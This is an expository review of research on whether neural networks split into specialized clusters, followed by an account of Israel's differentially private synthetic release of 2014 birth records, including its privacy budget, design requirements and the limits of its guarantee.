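In the retitled version, clustering VGG-16 by its weights across the whole network gives a Fisher statistic of 2.54 for accuracy loss and an effect measure of 1.205. The same Fisher statistic would result if 58% of a network's subclusters had larger accuracy losses than all their random groups and the others ranked at random. The effect measure corresponds to an accuracy loss about one and a half times as large for a subcluster as for a random group. This is the paper's best evidence that clusters found from weights alone can matter to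 a network's performance, though it comes from a single network.

For the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, the same two numbers are 1.50 and 0.682, almost exactly those in the invented example. Some subclusters are unusually important, while the typical one is less important than a random group. Hod and colleagues count this as a success because they were looking for a method that finds some modular groups, but it is a much weaker result than finding that a network divides into important parts.

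The table gives effect measures from the 2021 version, in which the figure for VGG-16 was slightly higher. The first three columns of results are for weight-based clustering of the whole network, and the last is for clustering by activity.

| Network and data | Accuracy loss | Range across classes | Visualization score | Visualization score, clustering by activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.123 | 0.701 | 1.003 | 1.020 |
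| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.837 | 0.527 | 0.998 | 0.933 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.682 | 0.407 | 0.871 | 1.327 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.245 | 0.763 | 1.043 | 1.066 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.061 | 1.046 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.915 | 0.957 | – | – |

Across all four clustering methods, the average subcluster was more important than a random group in only 7 of 20 combinations of network and method. The range across classes was below 1 in all 20. The fact that some subclusters do little does not fully explain this, because in VGG-16 switching off a subcluster did more damage than switching off a random group, yet spread it more evenly over the classes. The VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 were the one exception to the lack of class specialists. Their Fisher statistic for class range was 2.12, so a minority of their subclusters did affect some classes much more than others.

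The evidence for coherence with respect to input features was stronger. Hod and colleagues describe the effect measures for the visualization score as reliably above 1, and 16 of 20 were. But most of the effects are small. VGG-16's measure of 1.043, for example, means that the best image excited a subcluster about 9% more than a random group. The claim in the workshop version's abstract that image networks are often "highly clusterable and locally specialized" therefore seems too strong.

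The researchers' most intuitive example comes from MLPs trained to add two digits shown side by side, a task designed to encourage a division of labour. They visualised which pixels each first-layer subcluster responded to. Almost all the subclusters responded more strongly to one half of the image, and this bias was far clearer than in random groups of neurons.

Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen a network for groups that deserve a closer look. A person still has to work out what each group does and how it relates to the others. Hod and colleagues also acknowledge that important and coherent groups may not correspond to anything a person would find meaningful.

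### Copies of the same neuron

Redundancy could explain much of the evidence for specialization. If a cluster consists of near-copies of one neuron, a single image will excite them all, so the cluster will look coherent. It will also look important, because switching it off removes every copy at once, whereas switching off a random group of neurons would probably leave some in place.

Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think that redundancy is only part of the explanation. The first is that clustering by activity should detect copies more easily than clustering by weights, yet the two methods did about equally well overall. This holds for most of their networks, but not for the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose Fisher statistics for visualization were 2.34 and 2.67 with clustering by activity, and 1.46 and 1.00 with clustering by weights. These networks used dropout, which encourages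 redundancy.

Their second reason is that VGG networks trained without dropout or L2 regularization, which should contain fewer copies, often had higher scores. This check is unusable as published because the tables of lesion results and visualization results give the same numbers for these networks, row by row. Two different measurements would not agree to three decimal places throughout, so at least one set is presumably a copying error.

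Later work makes the worry more serious. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) analysed 249 small MLPs trained on MNIST. Dropout made the clusters much more distinct, with hardly any change in their number, because neurons within a cluster became near-copies of one another. Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to make clusters less distinct by spreading each function over many neurons. They suggest that this copying may also be why dropout made weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, some of the strongest clustering in those experiments reflects redundancy that protects against lost neurons more than a division into sub-tasks.

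They used four measures of how similar two neurons' functions are, each with and without normalization. Two are "upstream" measures, based on whether neurons are active for the same images and whether they are sensitive to the same pixels. The other two are "downstream" measures, based on whether neurons affect the same outputs and whether their effects on the network's error depend on each other. Their main finding was that measures of the same type mostly grouped the same neurons together, but upstream and downstream measures produced quite different clusters. Training reduced this disagreement only slightly.

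This may help explain the mixed results of the specialization paper, since the visualization score is an upstream measure and the range across classes is a downstream one. The neurons in a group can respond to the same patterns without contributing to the same answers. Whether a cluster has a function therefore depends on which kind of function is meant.

### Enmeshed networks and training for separation

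Even a cluster with a clear job is hard to study alone if it exchanges a lot of information with the rest of the network. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured the share of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters. The share was about 0.6 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and divided into two clusters, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They concluded that ordinary networks are highly enmeshed, and found a similar result in Pythia-70m, a small language model.

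This can be true alongside Filan and colleagues' finding that their networks were often more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. In the pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout, about 70% of the weight crossed between clusters, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. The difference is real, but most of the weight still crosses. Studying one cluster while ignoring the others requires the crossing share itself to be small. Unlike Filan and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues also looked at single layers, squared the weights and compared their clusters with random groupings of the neurons, not with shuffled weights.

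To address this, they divided the neurons into equal clusters in advance and rewarded the network during training for keeping its weights within them. This separated the clusters well. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned modular addition perfectly with almost no weight between clusters.

The effect of the separation is less clear, and the claims about it changed from version to version. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, a workshop paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), reported in its abstract that the clusters learned "different, disjoint, and smaller circuits" for the CIFAR-10 labels. A *circuit* here is the part of a network that remains after removing every connection that a given label doesn't need. An early version of the 2025 paper added that clusters specialize, with one both necessary and sufficient for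 recognizing deer and another for trucks. Showing that the training caused this requires a comparison with ordinary networks, whose blocks might specialize just as much. In the latest version, retitled *Studying Cross-Cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha and colleagues report that the clusters do not reliably become more specialized by task than those of ordinary networks.

The finding about smaller circuits held up. On average, circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 61.25% more parameters than those in the clustered network, which makes the clustered network's circuits about 38% smaller. Smaller circuits would take less work to investigate, even if no one could name what any cluster does. Some of the reduction probably follows directly from the training method, which pushes the weights between clusters towards zero, so fewer parameters need to be kept.

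Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on Wikipedia text with four clusters in its layers. Most predictions needed only one or two clusters after clustered training, while many needed three or four after ordinary fine-tuning. The clusters had become more self-sufficient but not necessarily more specialized, since four clusters that had all learned to predict the same common words would produce a similar result.

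### When structure leads to specialization

Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman of Imperial College London instead built networks with known modules and checked whether these specialized. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), each network has two modules with dense internal connections, and each module receives one handwritten digit. The network must output one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit if not. Each module could recognize its own digit and send the other module only a single bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

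Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p of possible connections between the modules. They measured structural modularity as Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which is 0 when every connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the modules separate. They measured specialization in three ways: how well another network could read each digit from a module's activity, how much switching off the module hurt recognition of each digit, and how steady the module's activity stayed when only one digit changed.

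All three measures showed only weak specialization even above Q = 0.4. At that level, p is about 0.11 and only 10% of all connections run between the modules. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version with larger modules, found that two of its three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where about 1% of connections run between the modules.

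These numbers are not directly comparable with the 70% of weight that crosses between Filan and colleagues' clusters, because two modules have fewer boundaries than twelve clusters and Q counts connections regardless of their strength. Still, it is hard to infer separate jobs from moderate clustering when the modules became entangled even on a task close to ideal for specialization.

Béna and Goodman also found that modules specialized more when they had few neurons and few connections between them, and when the two digits varied independently. When both modules saw both digits, specialization emerged mainly once a module was too small to recognize both by itself. The MLPs in Hod and colleagues' tests had four layers of 256 neurons for recognizing single digits, probably far more than they needed, which would have left little pressure to divide the work. In Béna and Goodman's networks, specialization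 also dropped as soon as well-connected modules began to communicate, a change that a single measurement on a finished computation would not show. Béna and Goodman point out that their networks are small and artificial, and that they could have missed specialized groups spread across both modules because they examined only the modules they had built.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) studied larger image networks in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, comparing clustered weights with a method in which modules compete for inputs. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, only the module with the strongest response stays on. Training rewards the network for choosing a module clearly on each image and for using all the modules about equally across images. This part of the training does not use class labels.

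They then measured how much the strongest module reveals about an image's class, on a scale from 0 to ln 4, or about 1.39. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ordinary networks scored 0.036, networks trained with Golechha and colleagues' method scored 0.049, and networks with competing modules scored 0.649. Accuracy was 58.8%, 57.7% and 57.8% respectively. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, tended to share a module. So modules can specialize with little loss of accuracy, but in these networks the specialization came almost entirely from controlling which neurons work on which input, rather than from separating the weights.

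In a lesion test from the same study, clustering the weights did increase specialization. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that most often responded to it most strongly, then switched off each module in turn. In the layer above, the accuracy loss on a module's own classes exceeded the loss on other classes by 21.9 percentage points with clustered weights, 11.0 with competing modules and 10.6 in ordinary networks. In the next layer, the gaps were 13.9, 18.2 and 6.8. However, clustering divided the classes unevenly. In the second of these layers, the classes were about as concentrated as if fewer than two modules had shared them equally, although there were four, whereas the competing modules had almost equal shares.

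## Publishing Israel's birth records with differential privacy

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published a dataset on 165,915 births from 2014, each of a single live baby. Each row gives the month of birth, the mother's age, the number of live births she has had, the week of gestation, and the baby's sex and weight. Hod and his doctoral supervisor, Ran Canetti, designed the release with people inside and outside the ministry, including health officials and the data stewards responsible for protecting the records. Hod and Canetti (2024) call the release a pilot.

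Researchers and policymakers can use such data, but deleting the names might not have protected the people in it. A neighbour who knew a woman's age and the month she gave birth might have found her row and learned how premature her baby was. The ministry instead published *synthetic data*, artificial records sampled from a statistical model fitted to the real ones. Synthetic data can still leak information about real people if the model fits their records too closely, so the designers also used differential privacy.

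### What differential privacy guarantees

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that turns a dataset into something publishable. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The number ε is the *privacy loss budget*, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0, changing one record would not affect the probability of any output, so the output would be useless. At ε = 1, changing one record can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely.

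The usual way to satisfy the definition is to add random noise. One record can change the number of births in March by at most 1, and this maximum change is the count's *sensitivity*. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε makes the count ε-differentially private. The typical error is then about 1 birth at ε = 1 and about 10 births at ε = 0.1.

The release relies on two consequences of the definition. Under *composition*, budgets add up, so two procedures with budgets of 4 and 0.99 have a combined budget of 4.99. Under *post-processing*, anything computed from a private output uses no more of the budget, provided that the computation doesn't use the original data again. The ministry can therefore sample as many records as it likes from a private model.

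### How the requirements shaped the data

Noisy summary tables would have been the simplest product to protect, but the officials refused them. They wanted individual records, which let users run analyses that nobody had planned. Hod and Canetti therefore turned to synthetic data, but the officials distrusted that too, because an artificial record may not resemble any actual birth.

Hod and Canetti responded with a requirement they call *faithfulness*. A released dataset is faithful if its records can be paired one-to-one with the original records so that nearly all the pairs are similar. The designers must set how much two paired records may differ and what share of records may lack an acceptable partner. The one-to-one condition prevents a thousand copies of one typical birth from counting as faithful to a varied population.

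The ministry needed tests for both faithfulness and statistical accuracy, because synthetic data can have one without the other. Suppose two real babies weigh 3,000 and 3,400 grams, and a synthetic baby can be paired with a real one only if their weights differ by at most 100 grams. Synthetic babies of 2,600 and 3,800 grams have the right average, but neither can be paired. Synthetic babies of 3,090 and 3,490 grams can both be paired, but their average is 90 grams too high.

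The data stewards also required that no row in the published file be unique. A reader who finds only one row matching an acquaintance may believe it describes that person, even though the model generated it. Hod and Canetti call this requirement *face privacy* because it concerns whether the data looks private to a reader. It resembles k-anonymity, an older rule that every combination of values must occur at least k times, with k = 2 in this case.

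Face privacy gives no formal protection. A file that listed every real record twice would have no unique rows but would reveal everything, and a differentially private file can contain many unique rows. Meeting the stewards' condition also removes unusual rows, and some researchers may care most about unusual births.

In a talk before the release, *Designing the Pilot Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2023), Hod said that privacy had to be rigorously guaranteed and also meet stakeholders' expectations. The design makes these separate requirements, which seems right because the stewards could check for unique rows themselves but would have had to take the mathematics largely on trust.

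### How the algorithm works

All computation on the original records took place in a secure environment managed by the ministry. The algorithm repeats the following round:

1. It draws a configuration at random. This specifies how to transform the data, which kind of generative model to use and how to set it up.
2. It fits the model to the original records with a budget of ε = 4.
3. It samples artificial records and discards any that violate a list of constraints.
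4. It removes unique rows.
5. It tests the result against a list of acceptance criteria, adding noise to each measurement, with a combined budget of ε = 0.99.

If the candidate passes every test, the algorithm outputs the dataset and the noisy test results. Otherwise it discards both and starts again.

The successful configuration used PrivBayes, a model that represents the data as a network of dependencies between fields. It might, for example, make birth weight depend on gestation week and sex. PrivBayes chooses the dependencies privately, adds noise to the corresponding tables, and then generates each record one field at a time. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to be post-processing, which uses no privacy budget. The tests in step 5 use some of the budget because they compare the candidate with the original records.

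The designers chose the model's budget so that a candidate would have at least a 10% chance of passing. At exactly 10%, the algorithm would need ten rounds on average, and under ordinary composition these would use a total budget of 49.9. Hod and Canetti instead used *private selection*, a method that Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar published in 2019. It uses only twice the budget of one round, however many rounds fail.

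The reason is short enough to give here. Let p be the probability that a round passes, and let q be the probability that a round produces one particular acceptable output y. The algorithm can output y in the first round, or in the second after one failure, and so on, so the total probability is

q + (1 − p)q + (1 − p)²q + … = q/p

Changing one record can multiply q by at most e^4.99 and divide p by at most e^4.99, so the ratio q/p can grow by a factor of at most e^9.98. This gives the published ε = 2 × (4 + 0.99) = 9.98. The calculation assumes that nobody learns how many rounds failed, because that number would reveal information about p.

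The released dataset was well within its accuracy limits. The error in its tables was 0.44%, against a limit of 1%, and mean birth weights were within 28.6 grams of the originals (less than 1% of a typical newborn's weight), against a limit of 100 grams. Faithfulness was closer to its limit. The designers allowed 5% of records to have no sufficiently similar original, and 3.9% had none, or roughly 6,500 records. The published results contain noise, so the true figures differ slightly.

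### Is a budget of 9.98 too large?

The formal guarantee at ε = 9.98 is weak, because changing one record could make some output about 21,600 times as likely. An attacker's odds can change by at most the same factor. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a record has a certain value could, in the worst case, become 68% sure of it. At ε = 1, that estimate could rise only to about 0.03%.

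Hod and Canetti's reply has three parts. The first is precedent. They capped the total ε at 10 to stay in the middle of the range of earlier releases. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, kept by the differential privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines, shows how wide this range is. A synthetic dataset on victims of human trafficking has an ε of 12, and OnTheMap, a US Census Bureau product on where people live and work, has 8.6. The bureau's data on graduates' earnings has 3, and a Microsoft dataset on broadband coverage has 0.2. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because some of these guarantees allow a small additional probability of failure and they protect different things. Apple's budgets, for instance, cover one user's data for one day.

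Precedent shows that the ministry's choice was not unusual, but it can't show that the choice was safe. Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) made this criticism themselves in *Attaxonomy*, noting that the cap came from releases in very different contexts and that it is unclear how well a level of protection carries over from one to another. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that companies and governments follow distinct policies when they configure differential privacy, and that practitioners justify their choice of ε in contrasting ways. A cap based on such a mixture of policies and justifications therefore has little principled basis.

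The second part of the reply is that differential privacy protects against an attacker who knows every record except one and has unlimited computing power, while real attackers usually know much less. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Desfontaines writes that even large budgets have protected surprisingly well against practical attacks, although the data is limited and researchers don't fully understand why. He also notes that a failed attack proves little, because somebody may later find a better one. His strongest argument is that organisations rejecting a large ε usually still publish, using ad hoc anonymisation that has no provable limit on privacy loss and that attackers have repeatedly broken.

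Third, the ministry published only samples and kept the fitted model secret. This probably helps protect common kinds of birth. If the model expects 1,000 records of some type, random sampling alone will typically move the published count by about 32, which would hide the effect of one person. Rare types, which most need protection, get much less sampling noise. Removing unique rows may help there, but nobody has quantified by how much.

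Taken together, these arguments make it plausible that the actual risk is far below the formal limit, without establishing it. Attacking the release would be the most direct way to find out more, and *Attaxonomy* provides a plan for doing so. Cummings and colleagues classify attacks by how the data arose, what the attacker knows and wants, and how to measure success. They then describe three possible attackers on the birth data:

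- One of Israel's four health organisations has complete records for its own members and might try to reconstruct the rest.
- A chain of baby shops may know a child's sex and birth date from purchases, and might want to infer how many children the mother has.
- A curious individual, such as a neighbour or a journalist, knows only published statistics.

The health organisation matters most for the second part of the reply because it already holds a substantial share of the dataset. This puts it closer to the worst-case attacker than the phrase "realistic attacker" suggests.

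Cummings and colleagues also proved limits on what the curious individual can achieve. If the best guess without the release would match a randomly chosen person's record with probability κ, then with the release the probability is at most e^ε × κ. This limit is almost uninformative for the birth data, because at ε = 9.98 it exceeds 100% once κ is above 1 in 21,600. κ is that high if at least eight of the 165,915 births share the same values in all six fields, which is almost certainly the case. The limit is another 165,915 times weaker for an attacker who only wants to match anybody in the dataset.

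Cummings and colleagues write that the designers could have carried out such attacks, by calculation or experiment, and given stakeholders the results. Cummings and colleagues did not carry them out in *Attaxonomy* either. An experiment would take fairly little work. The ministry could change a few unusual records, rerun the algorithm many times on both versions, and see how often an attacker can tell which version produced the output.

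### Errors and gaps in the guarantee

After the release, Hod and Canetti found and reported mistakes in their work. For one acceptance criterion, they had calculated the sensitivity as half its correct value, so the noise was half as large as it should have been and the test used a budget of 0.04 instead of 0.02. The 0.99 counted for testing already includes the larger amount, so the total of 9.98 still holds. They also found that they could have saved 0.43 of the budget.

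Three other problems, outside the arithmetic, make the guarantee for the whole process, from raw data to published file, slightly weaker than the theorem. The designers extended the list of constraints after looking at the raw data, so the list itself may reveal something about the records, and the privacy budget does not cover this. They also treated the number of records as public. Finally, the proofs assume perfectly precise random noise, but computers round their numbers, and attackers can sometimes exploit the rounding. None of these problems is likely to expose a particular family.

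The guarantee protects one birth, so it is weaker for a woman who had two separate births in 2014 and so has two records. Her privacy budget is up to 19.96, and the corresponding ratio is about 466 million. Few women can have had two separate births within twelve months, but their rarity could make them easier to recognise.

The guarantee also covers only this release. The ministry and Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics publish yearly birth tables without differential privacy, and approved researchers can take results out of the secure environment. An attacker can combine all of these, with no formal limit on what the combination reveals.

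Hod and Canetti deserve credit for disclosing so much, which is uncommon. The 2025 comparison of configurations found that companies reveal too little about their settings. Desfontaines calls the paper on the birth release thorough, and it has since passed peer review and appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025 as *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a public database where organisations can record their settings, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed to host. Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, told Harvard SEAS that audiences still always ask her how to choose ε.

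### Tuning without the real data

Hod and Canetti had to decide which configurations to try and how much privacy budget to allocate before they ran the algorithm. Experimenting on the Israeli records would have used up budget, so they experimented on public birth records from the United States. This let them estimate how accurate the data would be at different values of ε. It also let them narrow the options, which they needed to do because the secure environment had limited computing power.

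Using American data did not weaken the privacy guarantee. Every candidate still had to pass tests against the Israeli records, so if American births had been a poor guide, the likely result would have been more failed rounds or a larger budget than necessary. Other projects may not have a similar dataset to use, however. The US dataset was the only openly available one on births that Hod and Canetti found worldwide.

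In *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025), Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich tested whether language models could supply a substitute for public data. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 only a dataset's topic and a description of its columns, such as names and permitted values. In one method, the model wrote artificial records directly. In the other, it specified which variables influence which, assigned probabilities, and turned the result into a program that generates records. Neither method uses the sensitive data, so neither consumes any privacy budget.

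The substitutes worked best for pretraining, in which a classifier learns from public data before it learns privately from sensitive data. Hod and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a Spanish disability survey with 1,469 records, at ε = 1, pretraining on an earlier edition of the survey raised AUC by 0.19, and pretraining on records written by Claude raised it by 0.17. On US census data, pretraining on real or artificial public data did not help with all 23,006 records, but both kinds helped when the researchers kept only 5% of the records.

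The evidence is weaker for the other tasks that the birth release needed help with. No method was consistently best for choosing the settings of synthetic data generators. With PrivBayes on the census data, the language models' records led to better choices than real data from Massachusetts, but the models had probably seen much US census data in training. On the disability survey, real public data was best for preserving the tables, with a loss of 0.097 compared with 0.227 for Claude's records. Data with random relationships between the columns sometimes did as well as any other data, which suggests that tuning may only require data with some structure, even if that structure is wrong.

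Designers choose a privacy budget by estimating how accuracy changes with ε. Real public data ranked first or second for this task in the vast majority of cases, a result Hod and colleagues could not explain by the public data's similarity to the private data. A ministry without a counterpart to the US records could therefore use a language model to rule out bad configurations, but would have less reason to trust the model's data when setting ε.

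Israel's ministry would no longer have this problem with births, because it could tune a new release on the 2014 one with no further privacy loss, thanks to post-processing. It does not seem to have released another year by 2026, and Desfontaines's list includes only the 2014 dataset. If it did release more years, a woman who gave birth in several of the published years would have a record in each, and by composition her privacy losses would add up.
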